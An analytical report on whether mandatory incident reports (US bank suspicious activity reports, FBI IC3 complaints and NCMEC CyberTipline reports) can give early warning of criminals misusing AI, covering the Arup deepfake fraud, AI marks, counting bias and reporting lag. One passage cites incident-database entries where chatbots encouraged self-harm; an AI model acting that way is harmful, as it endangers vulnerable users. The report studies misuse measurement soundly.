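# Mandatory incident reports as an early warning of AI misuse

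## How an incident report becomes a warning

Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty to tell a named authority about a defined kind of event, usually by a deadline. Governments use it where each organisation sees only its own incidents and someone needs to see them all. US agencies collect reports of aircraft incidents, safety defects in cars and bad reactions to vaccines. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and similar duties apply to online platforms that find child abuse images, critical infrastructure operators that suffer cyberattacks, and companies that lose personal data.

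Lawmakers wrote most of these reporting duties before generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) came into wide use. Criminals now use it to fake faces and voices, make abuse images and help break into computers. Organisations already have to report fraud, abuse material and break-ins, so their reports might give an early sign that AI plays a part in a growing share of these crimes. That depends largely on what happens to a report between the incident and the publication of figures.

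AI misuse means a person's use of an AI system to cause harm, such as cloning an executive's voice to extract a payment. It excludes cases where an AI system fails on its own or acts against its instructions. Official definitions of AI incidents often cover both. The OECD, for example, defines an AI incident as one in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). A rise in such incidents could therefore reflect more misuse or only more malfunctions.

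*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) says the designers of a reporting system must decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must file, who else may file, and who gets the information. The reporter is the organisation that must file, and the receiver is the authority or body that collects the reports. When a US bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), the bank is the reporter and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, is the receiver.

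An early warning is a statement that a form of misuse has appeared or is growing, made in time for other people to protect themselves. An investigator can produce one by reading a single report closely and working out how the misuse was done, or an analyst can count thousands of reports to see whether a kind of crime is on the rise. Sidhu and colleagues draw the same distinction, between causal analysis of one incident and aggregate analysis across many, and note that aggregate analysis needs a common taxonomy and reporting system. One good description is enough to warn people about a new method, but an analyst claiming a trend needs many reporters to have described the same thing in the same way for years, plus a total to divide the count by.

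### One deepfake fraud, from the event to the warning

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or sound recording that someone has made or altered with AI. Fraudsters used deepfakes to take HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million, from the engineering firm Arup. According to the South China Morning Post, an employee in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office received a message in mid-January 2024 about a secret transaction, seemingly from the firm's chief financial officer (CFO) in Britain. The employee then joined a video conference with what looked like the CFO and other colleagues. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024, gives the police's reconstruction. The fraudsters had recorded the conference beforehand, using public clips of the CFO's face and voice, so the figures on the screen could not respond to anything. The fake CFO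 gave instructions and ended the meeting on a pretext, and the fraudsters carried on by instant message.

Someone then has to discover the crime before it can be counted. The employee was suspicious at first but put the doubts aside, Fortune (2024) reported, and made 15 transfers to five accounts within a week before realising it was a fraud, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. By the time police received the complaint on 29 January, all the money had gone, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported. The fraud came to light in about two weeks, which is quick, probably because the loss was so large, at HK$200 million. In the earliest deepfake case in the police's records, a syndicate used a face-swapping program to apply for online loans totalling HK$200,000 from September 2022 until July 2023. Police intelligence work uncovered that scheme in August 2023, eleven months after it began.

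Somebody must also suspect AI. Arup's employee could report that the money was gone and that the CFO had not really been on the call, but investigators had to work out how the video was made, and in June 2024 the government still described their account as something the police "believed". Banks have a similar problem with forged identity documents. In an alert on deepfake fraud, FinCEN (2024) wrote that banks often find AI-made documents only when they recheck a customer's account-opening papers. Some rechecked them because they had already noticed odd activity in the account. FinCEN lists signs to look for, such as a photograph that does not fit the stated age or a hit from detection software, but adds that none of them is proof by itself. So people tend to notice a problem with the money first and suspect AI later, if at all.

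Arup's complaint was a victim's report to the police. In a mandatory system, the law also has to oblige someone to report. If a US bank had sent the money, the relevant rule would have been *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It covers transactions of at least $5,000 where the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the payment has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer. Arup's transfers averaged about $1.7 million, well above the threshold, but the bank might not have been suspicious, because an authorised employee of a firm with 18,000 staff was paying money out of the firm's own account. Fifteen transfers to five accounts in a week might have struck the bank as odd. Even then, the bank would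 not have seen the video call and would have had no reason to mention AI in its report.

The US rule covers attempted transactions, so a bank may have to report a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a fraudulent payment that a clerk stopped. As Sidhu and colleagues read it, the EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" mainly when harm has already happened, which excludes some of the most useful early evidence.

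Once a case meets the reporting threshold, a US bank has 30 days from first detecting the relevant facts to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), or up to 60 if it has no suspect. Had a bank learned of the Arup fraud on 29 January 2024, its deadline would have been 28 February, or 29 March without a suspect. The deadline runs from detection, so it does not limit how long after the event the report is filed. Some reporters will not file even when they must. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as vaccine reactions. More than one bank may also report the same fraud, since a bank that held one of the five accounts that received the Arup money would have its own grounds to file. Outside some narrow exceptions, neither the bank nor any official may reveal that a SAR exists, so in practice a public warning has to come from the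 government.

Before anyone can count the reports, the receiver has to code them, which means sorting them into categories or attaching labels. To identify the relevant reports, the receiver needs an AI mark, which is anything in a report that indicates AI was involved, such as a checkbox, a form field, a search term or words in the free text. FinCEN's mark for deepfakes is a search term, FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD, which it asks but does not require banks to write in a notes field and again in the narrative. The term dates from 13 November 2024. Any SAR about the Arup fraud filed within the deadline would have been submitted many months earlier, so an analyst could find it only by searching the narrative for words like "deepfake".

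Hong Kong's police do better in one respect, because they have kept separate figures for deepfake fraud since 2023. They do not do this for every crime. When asked in July 2026 how many blackmail cases involved AI-generated material, the Hong Kong government replied in *LCQ11* that the police had received 2,143 blackmail cases since the start of 2025 and kept no breakdown, as AI is "merely one of the tools or means" of committing the offence. This is a reasonable way to organise criminal statistics, but it means that a rise in AI-assisted blackmail would appear only as a rise in blackmail overall.

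Incident figures can also change because the categories change. *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026), a government paper to the Hong Kong Legislative Council, gives police figures for 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026. Its table lists 1,026 cases of "payment link fraud" and a dash for 2025, because the police began to class it as a technology crime only in 2026. The table has no category for AI, though the text says the police recorded no deepfake-related scams in those five months.

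That zero may be correct, but the police handled 9,807 cases of internet deception in the period, and it seems more likely that a few involved a fake face or voice that no one recognised or recorded. One standing problem with raw incident counts, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), is that people take sparse or missing data for an absence of harm.

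The analyst who counts the coded reports must also decide what to count. In 2024 a legislator quoted a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of that year. The police had one case for that quarter, Arup's. The study and the police were almost certainly counting different things. A single entry can also represent many harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but their estimate of the number of harms behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

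The last step is the published warning. In the Arup case, Hong Kong's police spoke publicly on 4 February 2024, six days after the complaint. They warned the public without needing to name the company, which came forward only in May. By 8 February the Judiciary Police in neighbouring Macau had published their own notice, *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam* (2024), which described the fake conference. FinCEN's alert followed on 13 November, more than nine months after the complaint. It drew on press coverage as well as bank reports, which had described deepfakes more and more often since 2023, though the alert gives no figure for the increase. One of the sources it cites on executive impersonation is a CNN story about the Hong Kong case.

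One detailed complaint to the police warned people about the method months before the mandatory reports did. That is a single case, and an unusually large and newsworthy one. Mandatory reports might show how common the method is and how fast it is spreading, which no single complaint can do.

### What a count of AI marks measures

Suppose N incidents of some crime happen in a year, and criminals use AI in a share p of them. Each incident has a chance q of being reported. Among reported incidents that involved AI misuse, a share s carry an AI mark; s is the mark's sensitivity. Among reported incidents that did not involve AI misuse, a share f carry a false mark because a victim guessed wrong or a clerk ticked the wrong box.

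Of the N incidents, Nq lead to reports. Nqp of those involve AI, and Nqps of them carry the mark. The other Nq(1 − p) do not involve AI, and Nq(1 − p)f of them carry a false mark. Adding the two gives the expected number of AI-marked reports:

Y = N q [p s + (1 − p) f]

The numbers in the table are invented. They are based on 100,000 incidents a year and a 20% chance that each is reported, which gives 20,000 reports a year, and on a false-mark rate of 1%.

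| Scenario | AI share p | Sensitivity s | True marks | False marks | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 5% | 10% | 100 | 190 | 290 |
| AI misuse doubles | 10% | 10% | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| Reporters label better | 5% | 20% | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| Misuse doubles, fakes get harder to spot | 10% | 5% | 100 | 180 | 280 |

In the starting year about two thirds of the marks are false, because the 1% false-mark rate applies to 19,000 reports while the 10% sensitivity applies to only 1,000. These false marks dampen changes in the total, so when AI misuse doubles, the count rises by less than a third, from 290 to 380. If misuse stays the same but reporters get better at labelling, the count rises to 390. An official who saw only the totals could not tell which had happened.

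The bottom row is worse, because misuse doubles and the count falls. This is plausible, since the FBI warned in its annual report on internet crime for 2025 that AI-made content is getting harder to detect as well as easier to make. The same report had the FBI's first section on AI, with 22,364 AI-related complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The complaint count is a real example of Y. There is no earlier count to compare it with, and a rise in the next one could reflect more misuse, better labelling or more people knowing that AI fraud exists.

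An obvious fix is to divide the number of marked reports by the number of all reports of the same kind of crime. In the example, the marked share goes from 1.45% to 1.9% when misuse doubles. Dividing removes N and q, so a general surge in crime or in the habit of reporting it no longer distorts the figure. The share still depends on s and f, which analysts can correct for if they can estimate them independently, usually by checking a sample of reports by hand. Dividing also works only if AI-assisted incidents are as likely as others to be reported, and they may not be. For example, a bank that never notices a forged passport won't report the account.

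Even a perfect estimate of p would not show why the number of AI-assisted incidents had changed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw counts combine people's readiness to report, how much people use AI, and the harm done per use. Readiness to report is q, and the other two both affect Np, the number of AI-assisted incidents. Np could double because criminals have found a much better tool, or because twice as many of them use the old one. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants a warning, but it matters a lot to an AI company deciding whether its safeguards have failed.

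### The cost of a late figure

Lag is the time from an event to a published figure or warning that includes it. A late figure does little harm when a crime holds steady, but it understates the present level when the crime is growing quickly. If misuse doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) over L months, so a figure that is L months old is too low by that factor. With a doubling time of six months and a lag of eight, the factor is 2^(8/6), or about 2.5. Yearly totals understate the present level further, because most of the year was already well in the past when it ended. On the same assumptions, when an annual total comes out eight months after the year ends, the current monthly level is about 4.7 times the monthly average in the total.

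Eight months is a realistic lag. Under a 2020 law, FinCEN publishes studies of trends in bank reports (FinCEN, 2026). FinCEN's *Financial Trend Analyses* lists a study of financial exploitation of the elderly that covers June 2022 to June 2023 and came out in April 2024, ten months after the period ended. A study of identity-related reports from 2021 appeared in January 2024, two years after the period ended. Anything that doubles every six months grows by a factor of 16 during a two-year lag.

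In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports that banks and other firms had filed between 8 September 2023 and the end of 2025 about suspected digital-asset investment scams, in which fraudsters talk victims into fake cryptocurrency investments. The number of reports grew by nearly 11% a month (Greig, 2026, *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports*), doubling about every six and a half months. If that pace continued, reports were arriving at about 2.3 times the December 2025 rate when the analysis was published. The scams themselves happened more than eight months before publication, because the victim or the bank first had to notice the scam, and filing then took up to 60 days.

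The growth rate probably also overstates how fast these scams grew. The series starts on the day FinCEN published its first alert about them, and some of the early growth probably came from banks learning to recognise and label the scams. In the formula, that would be a rise in s, separate from any change in what the scammers were doing.

Hong Kong's police figures are much more recent. The paper for legislators went out in July 2026 with data to the end of May, a lag of about six weeks, in which something that doubles every six months grows by a factor of only 1.2. But the paper's table has no category for AI. FinCEN has a search term for deepfakes, but its trend studies take most of a year.

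Three questions apply to each reporting system. The first is how good the data are, which depends on who has to report, how many of them do, and whether there is a total from which to calculate a rate. The second is whether anyone can establish that the offender used AI, and how often reports fail to mark AI use or mark it when there was none. The third is how long the figures take to arrive, measured from the event rather than from the date the report was filed.

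## Fraud reports from banks and victims

Two American collections of fraud reports are large enough to show a trend. Banks and other financial firms must send suspicious activity reports (SARs) to FinCEN, and victims can complain to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which opened in 2000. Bank staff can trace the payments but rarely see the messages, calls or videos that persuaded a customer to send money. Victims have seen that material but seldom know how the fraudster made it.

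### How firms fill in a SAR

Banks file SARs, and so do casinos, insurers, securities firms, mortgage companies, dealers in precious metals and money services businesses (firms that transfer money, cash cheques or change currency). The filer ticks a coded box for each type of activity that applies, such as 34(z) for "Fraud – Other". One SAR can list several types, so FinCEN's totals for the different types add up to more than the number of SARs. The filer also writes a free-text narrative explaining what happened and why it looked suspicious, and field 2 holds a short note to FinCEN.

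FinCEN's alerts about particular crimes usually include a search term, like the one for deepfakes, for filers to write in both places. Daniels (2024), testifying for FinCEN before a House committee, explained that the terms help FinCEN and law enforcement find and review the reports on a topic. If most filers forget the term, an investigator can still find a few dozen good cases, but an analyst can't reliably measure a trend unless filers forget it about equally often every year. In a July 2026 alert on student-aid fraud, FinCEN (2026) asked filers to use a search term and box 34(z) together, which at least gives an analyst two ways to find the same report.

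Even the total number of SARs varies by source. In *More SARs, not better ones*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, Butler reports that firms filed more than 4.1 million in 2025, almost 8% more than in 2024. FinCEN's annual review gives 4.8 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up about 2% from 4.7 million. Butler says FinCEN's published figures leave out follow-up reports on continuing suspicious activity (about 15% of filings) and corrected reports (another 5%). Adding these to 4.1 million gives roughly 4.9 million, close to the review's total, so the review probably does include them.

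The counts disagreed about the previous year too. Using preliminary data, Simons (2025) found in *SARs Report for 2024* that reports fell slightly in 2024, the first fall in a decade, while FinCEN's review shows a rise from 4.6 million to 4.7 million. This is partly because one count uses calendar years and the other uses fiscal years. The choice of total still affects the calculated share of reports that involve deepfakes. If deepfake reports had grown by 5% in 2025, their share would have fallen using Butler's total and risen using FinCEN's.

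A few firms also file a large share of the reports. The ten largest filers submitted about 45% of all SARs in fiscal 2024 (FinCEN, 2025). Butler writes that the average community bank files fewer than one a week and the largest institutions more than 500 a day. If one of those ten gave its investigators a new template with a prompt for the deepfake term, the national count of SARs containing the term could jump within a month while the amount of fraud stayed the same. A small bank could also be the first to see a new method and label it correctly, and nobody looking at national totals would notice.

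### The deepfake search term

Many of the SARs behind FinCEN's November 2024 alert concerned fake identity documents. Criminals altered a real photograph or generated a new one, put it on a driving licence or passport, and combined it with stolen or invented personal details. Some got past banks' checks and opened accounts, which they used to receive and launder the proceeds of cheque fraud, credit card fraud, loan fraud and false unemployment claims. FinCEN also warned about cloned voices of relatives and fake executives, but for these it mostly cited other agencies and the press.

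Banks can find some signs of a forged identity themselves. If an employee doubts a customer's photograph, a reverse image search may lead to an online gallery of AI-made faces. During a live video check, the customer may complain of repeated technical glitches, ask to switch to another channel, or use webcam software that can play a recording. These signs don't help detect a case like Arup's, where a genuine customer made the payment. FinCEN's definition of deepfakes includes AI-written text, so it would cover a romance scam run by a chatbot, but filers probably use the term much more often for forged identities.

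Banks may also attach the deepfake term by mistake. FinCEN asks them to use it when they suspect a deepfake, but several of the agency's warning signs, such as a photo that looks too young for the date of birth, could equally result from a stolen passport or an ordinary photo edit. Banks don't have to confirm that a deepfake was used before they file a SAR.

Filers may also choose another search term instead of the deepfake one. FinCEN's (2026) list had more than eighty entries in July 2026, sixteen of them newer than the deepfake alert. If someone used an AI-made passport card to open an account that then received money from a romance scam, the filer could justify at least the terms for counterfeit passport cards and deepfakes, as well as the one for crypto investment scams if the money went into a fake crypto platform. The filer can include them all, but a busy one may stop at the first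 that fits.

FinCEN does not appear to have published any count of SARs that carry the deepfake term, though it has published counts for other terms. Its review of fiscal 2024 lists about 1,250 SARs for fraud against a pandemic tax credit, 320 for the financing of Hamas and 210 for counterfeit US passport cards. FinCEN introduced the deepfake term in the following fiscal year, and its review of that year lists the deepfake alert but gives no count for any term. Its page of trend analyses had nothing on deepfakes in late June 2026, and the studies it published in August and September 2026 dealt with human smuggling and crypto scams. Two years after the alert, the public evidence from SARs about the growth of deepfake fraud is still FinCEN's remark that reports of it increased in 2023 and 2024.

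The number of SARs that use the deepfake term could be very small. The closest comparison is the passport-card notice, which also concerns forged identity documents and whose term appeared in 210 SARs over five and a half months. If banks used the deepfake term equally often, it would appear in about 460 SARs a year, roughly one in 10,000. One large bank could double that by changing how it fills in its reports. But a term can become widely used, as the human smuggling term did, appearing in 29,266 reports in 2024.

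FinCEN could find out how often filers leave out the deepfake term. It noticed the increase before the term existed, so its analysts must have found those SARs some other way, presumably by reading or searching the narratives. They could run the same search on SARs filed after November 2024 to estimate the term's sensitivity, meaning the share of narratives about deepfakes that include it. This would miss fakes that no bank noticed. Outside researchers cannot do this because SARs are confidential.

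### Three series that can be checked against something else

FinCEN's published trends for other crimes give some idea of how well a count of SARs follows events. The clearest case is human smuggling. FinCEN (2026) found that firms filed 67,540 reports in three years using the search term from its January 2023 alert on smuggling across the south-west border. According to Orrick's *FinCEN analysis finds financial institutions flagged $4.9B in suspected human smuggling activity* (2026), a law firm's summary, they filed 29,266 in 2024 and 11,018 in 2025, which leaves 27,256 for 2023. FinCEN noted that the 62% fall in 2025 coincided with a significant decline in illegal border crossings.

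The fall in smuggling reports is more convincing than a rise would have been. The term was two years old by 2025, so the change can't be due to firms learning a new label, though some may have lost interest in it. The result probably does not carry over to deepfakes, because a forged face leaves no trail in payment records comparable to that of smuggling. FinCEN found that money services businesses filed about 97% of the reports. Their staff could recognise suspicious payments because the money was going to places along migration routes, or because the sender and recipient had no verifiable family tie. When fewer people crossed the border, there were fewer such payments to notice.

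The smuggling data also look different depending on whether an analyst counts reports or dollars. Banks and other depository institutions filed only about 3% of the reports, but those covered about 61% of the money, or some $3 billion. The number of reports therefore mostly reflects how money transfer firms file, while the dollar total mostly reflects how banks do. An analyst who tracked the value of suspected deepfake fraud might likewise end up tracking a few large bank cases.

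FinCEN's series on crypto investment scams has a steep rise in it. In the analysis that FinCEN published on 3 September 2026, the monthly number of reports goes from 590 in October 2023 to 2,482 in December 2025. That is a factor of 4.2 in 26 months, and the compound monthly growth rate is

(2,482 / 590)^(1/26) − 1 ≈ 5.7%

ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN identifies nearly $13B in suspected crypto investment scams* (2026) gives the higher rate that Greig reported, an average of 10.9% month over month. Both rates are correct, but the higher one is an average of the separate monthly changes, which overstates growth whenever the numbers fluctuate. If reports rise by 50% one month and fall by a third the next, they return to their original level, but the two changes average about 8%. If reports had compounded at 10.9% a month, there would have been about 8,700 in December 2025.

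At 5.7% a month, reports double about once a year. The analysis came out eight months after its data ended. In that time, reports would grow by a factor of about 1.6 at this rate, compared with 2.3 at the higher rate. If the trend continued, firms were sending FinCEN about 3,900 of these reports a month by the time it published the figure of 2,482.

Some of the rise in SARs may have come from firms learning to use the search term, which FinCEN introduced on the day its series began. As a rough check, the FBI's IC3 received 61,559 complaints about crypto investment fraud in 2025, 48% more than in 2024, while SARs grew 5.7% a month, or about 94% a year. The periods differ, and victims' reporting habits can also affect the FBI's count, but if its figure is closer to the true growth in fraud, a sizeable part of the growth in SARs came from better labelling.

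In ransomware attacks, criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. Financial firms filed 7,395 reports about ransomware for 2022 to 2024, but these described only 4,194 incidents, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reports ransomware payments exceeded $2.1B from 2022 to 2024* (2025). FinCEN had to match the reports to each other to count the incidents. Counting each report as a separate incident would have overstated the total by about three quarters.

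The same summary counts 3,075 reports and about $2.4 billion in payments from 2013 to 2021, an average of roughly 340 reports and $270 million a year. Reports therefore rose sevenfold, to 2,465 a year, while payments rose less than threefold, to $700 million. Smaller ransoms would explain some of the gap. Much of the rest is probably firms reporting payments that they would once have missed or ignored. Someone watching only the number of reports would have seen much faster growth in ransomware than someone watching payments.

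### How long FinCEN's studies take

FinCEN's studies vary a good deal in how soon they appear after the last month they cover.

| Subject of the study | Period covered | Published | Delay after the period ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | January–June 2021 | October 2021 | 3½ months |
| Ransomware | July–December 2021 | November 2022 | 10 months |
| Business email fraud in property sales | 2020–2021 | March 2023 | 15 months |
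| Cryptocurrency in child exploitation and trafficking | 2020–2021 | February 2024 | 25 months |
| Cheque fraud from stolen mail | February–August 2023 | September 2024 | 12 months |
| Chinese money laundering networks | 2020–2024 | August 2025 | 8 months |
| Ransomware | 2022–2024 | December 2025 | 11 months |
| Human smuggling | 2023–2025 | August 2026 | 7½ months |
| Crypto investment scams | September 2023–December 2025 | September 2026 | 8 months |

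FinCEN's first ransomware study took three and a half months, so the agency can work fast. The longer delays probably have more to do with staff and priorities than with the data. For fast-growing crimes, a quick count every quarter would be more useful than a careful study every two years, even if the count included some duplicates.

FinCEN can also warn without counting, as it did with deepfakes, though that alert still came at least ten months after the increase began.

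### What victims tell the FBI

Complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) are voluntary. In 2025 it received 1,008,597, passing one million in a year for the first time, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). IC3 marked 22,364 of the complaints as AI-related, and these made up 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses.

The mark is what the FBI calls a descriptor, which it uses to track a tool or medium across all types of crime. The FBI defines the mark as meaning that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence".

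The definition does not require that the fraudster used AI. A victim who writes that the voice on the phone sounded cloned has referred to AI, and so has one who reports investing in a fake "AI trading bot" that was only a website and a sales pitch. Some investment complaints are very likely of the second kind, since AI has been easy to sell to investors.

Each complaint has a single crime type, and IC3 applies the AI descriptor only after someone has selected one. But the AI complaints listed by crime type in the FBI's tables add up to 13,496, which leaves almost 8,900, or 40% of the total, with no type. For all complaints the gap is 24%. The FBI doesn't explain the difference. Complaints that mention AI may more often be too vague to classify, in which case a fair number of the descriptors would be wrong.

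The last column gives AI complaints as a share of all complaints of the same type, based on the FBI's published counts.

| Crime type | All complaints, 2025 | AI-related | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
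| Tech support fraud | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |

Phishing and business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment, come last. Both rely on official-sounding messages, which are among the easiest things to write with a chatbot, and the FBI describes criminals using AI this way to imitate chief executives. It seems unlikely that criminals use AI fifteen times as often in investment fraud as in phishing. Victims are probably just more apt to suspect AI when they see a strange video of a celebrity than when they read a well-written email.

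What a victim can notice depends on the medium. An email doesn't show how it was written. A phone call is usually over before the victim has any doubts, and few people record their calls. An investigator may be able to examine a video afterwards, though good fakes are getting harder to spot. When scammers use chatbots to run thousands of conversations, every conversation looks different and each victim sees only one, so only someone who can compare them could detect the method.

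The FBI infers that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, because only $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses were marked as involving AI. This is plausible, but the figures would look the same if victims always spotted AI and fraudsters used it in scams that made up about 7% of losses. Better evidence comes from an FBI operation that contacts people while they are still sending money to crypto scammers. Of the 3,780 victims it notified in 2025, 78% did not know they were being scammed (SecureWorld, 2026), so they would not have identified any AI behind the scam.

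Ignoring cases wrongly marked as involving AI, the 6% for investment fraud is the true AI share multiplied by the rate at which victims recognise AI. The true share would be 6% if victims always recognised it, and 60% if they recognised it one time in ten. The FBI's data doesn't indicate how often they do.

Some groups of victims may also recognize AI more readily than others. Among complainants aged 60 or over, 1.6% of complaints were marked as involving AI, compared with 2.7% among those aged 17 or under. Young people may encounter more AI in the crimes that target them, especially extortion, or they may be quicker to suspect it. If they are quicker to suspect it, the national share could rise because the public became more familiar with deepfakes, even if criminals' use of AI did not increase.

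IC3 reports quickly. The FBI had published its figures for 2025 by early April 2026, about three months after the year ended and at least four months before FinCEN's studies of the same year. The FBI also issues public notices during the year. In December 2024 it warned that criminals were using generative AI for financial fraud, sixteen months before it had a count of such complaints. In December 2025 it warned about doctored photographs that extortionists send as "proof of life" in fake kidnappings.

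IC3 and FinCEN also mark AI differently. IC3's descriptor covers any mention of AI by anyone, so it is prone to false marks. FinCEN's term depends on a trained bank employee remembering to write it, so a SAR with the term is more likely to involve a real deepfake, but many SARs that involve one will lack the term. The CyberTipline, which takes reports of child abuse images, has a checkbox instead. Because the IC3 and FinCEN series have different weaknesses, a rise in both at once would be stronger evidence than a rise in only one. Only the FBI, which runs IC3, has published a number so far.

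### Whether anyone uses the reports

Some critics doubt that the reports do much good. Jim Richards, who used to run anti-money-laundering compliance at Wells Fargo, argues in Butler's article that banks never get into trouble for filing too many SARs, only for missing or late ones, so they file whenever they are in doubt. As an example of the result, Butler cites the reports on marijuana businesses, which banks have filed under special guidance since 2014. Twelve years later, there is still no clear public account of whether they led to anything.

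Investigators, however, report using suspicious activity reports (SARs) widely. In FinCEN's review of fiscal 2025, IRS Criminal Investigation says it searched data from SARs and related filings in 94% of its cases. About 12% of its new investigations began with such a filing, and nine in ten of those began with a SAR. The FBI linked 39% of its active investigations into complex financial crime to a SAR or a report of a large cash transaction. In a FinCEN survey of people who search the database, 91% of respondents found the data valuable. But only about 1,400 people responded, though the database had more than 12,000 users the year before, and FinCEN cautions that the low response may limit the usefulness of the results.

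Both sides can be right, because most financial investigations could draw on SARs even if most SARs contribute to no investigation. Across five FBI programmes, about 20,100 SARs in fiscal 2025 concerned someone under FBI investigation, or about 0.4% of the 4.8 million that firms filed that year. The true share of useful reports must be higher, because other agencies also use SARs and 464 have access to the search tool.

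This objection matters less for early warning than for police work, because a SAR that no detective opens can still count towards a trend if it has the right label. The bigger problem is that an employee who expects nobody to read the report has little reason to look up which of eighty search terms applies, or to add a sentence about why the customer's face looked wrong.

### Changes that could break the series

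Guidance from October 2025 gives firms more flexibility over follow-up reports on activity that they have already reported. Richards says the published numbers never included follow-ups and so expects no effect on them. That may be true of the counts that Butler uses, but FinCEN's 4.8 million probably does include follow-ups, so this total could fall while the number of new suspicions stays the same. The guidance could also affect counts of search terms. If a bank includes the deepfake term in its first report on an account and in every follow-up, fewer follow-ups would mean fewer reports containing the term for the same amount of fraud.

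In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a further change to its rules, which could also alter what firms choose to file. If banks responded by dropping the reports they file only out of caution, the SARs might become more useful to investigators, but the figures might be harder to compare with those of earlier years. For example, if banks dropped 15% of their filings and none of those mentioned deepfakes, the share of SARs with the deepfake term would rise by about 18% even if the number of deepfakes stayed the same.

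AI could instead push the total up. Butler expects banks to start using AI agents to screen cases and write reports, with a surge in filings over the next two to four years. A small team that now handles a few cases a week might get through dozens. The labels would change too, since a drafting program can add the right search term every time, or add the deepfake term to any case with a blurry photograph. Narratives might also begin to mention the bank's own AI ("our AI system flagged the transfer"), and an analyst who searched them for "AI" would count those as misuse. An analyst could correct for much of this by using the dates when each of the ten largest filers changed its software, but FinCEN doesn't publish them.

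## Child abuse reports and the "Generative AI" checkbox

Online services that find child sexual abuse material can tell whether someone used AI more easily than banks or fraud victims can. They often hold the file itself, and a company that runs an image generator may also hold the user's request. Under US law, their reports all go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit that Congress established. NCMEC has run the CyberTipline since 1998 and has counted AI-related reports since January 2023. It counted 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. More than a million of the 2025 reports did not involve AI misuse, and nearly all of those did not involve abuse material either.

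### What online services must report

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires an online service that gains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence involving child abuse material to report it "as soon as reasonably possible". Unlike banks, online services have no deadline set in days. They may, but do not have to, report an offence that someone seems to be planning.

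The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, added child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children to the offences that services must report. It also raised the fines. A service with at least 100 million monthly users now faces up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report, and up to $1 million for a later one.

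The law does not require a service to look for the material. A company that never scans its users' files doesn't learn what is in them, so it has nothing to report. When a company does report, it includes information about the user, the place, the time and even the file itself "at the sole discretion of the provider", so a nearly empty report is legal.

The penalties also encourage services to report more, as they do with banks. A service can be fined for failing to report but not for reporting too much, and a neighbouring section of the law protects it from most lawsuits over its reports.

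According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, only about 170,000 of them from the public. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports, but just over 300 sent any that year, and five of those sent more than three quarters of the companies' reports. The law lets NCMEC share the reports' contents with the police and the companies concerned, or in response to legal process, but with almost nobody else. Outside researchers therefore have only its published totals.

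Changes to the reporting duty can greatly affect those totals. Platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, a twelvefold rise that NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes to the REPORT Act. The new reports probably give a more accurate picture of trafficking, but they don't show that trafficking itself grew twelvefold.

### How 485,000 reports became a flood of AI images

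In October 2023 NCMEC added an option to its form for marking a file as AI-generated. The form's technical documentation defines the option that way, but companies also used it for other things. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes what a Stanford team learned from interviewing AI companies, other online services and NCMEC staff. A company might tick "Generative AI" because a user had made an abuse image, typed a request for one or uploaded an existing one to an AI tool, or because the company had found abuse material in the data it was collecting to train a model. The company could explain the reason in a free-text box or leave the box blank.

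The count was already hard to interpret in 2024. NCMEC's *Briefly*, a policy note, gives just over 7,000 AI-related reports for the first half of that year, which leaves about 60,000 for the second half. NCMEC says part of the year's rise came from more AI companies reporting and from companies starting to report typed requests and uploads as well as generated images.

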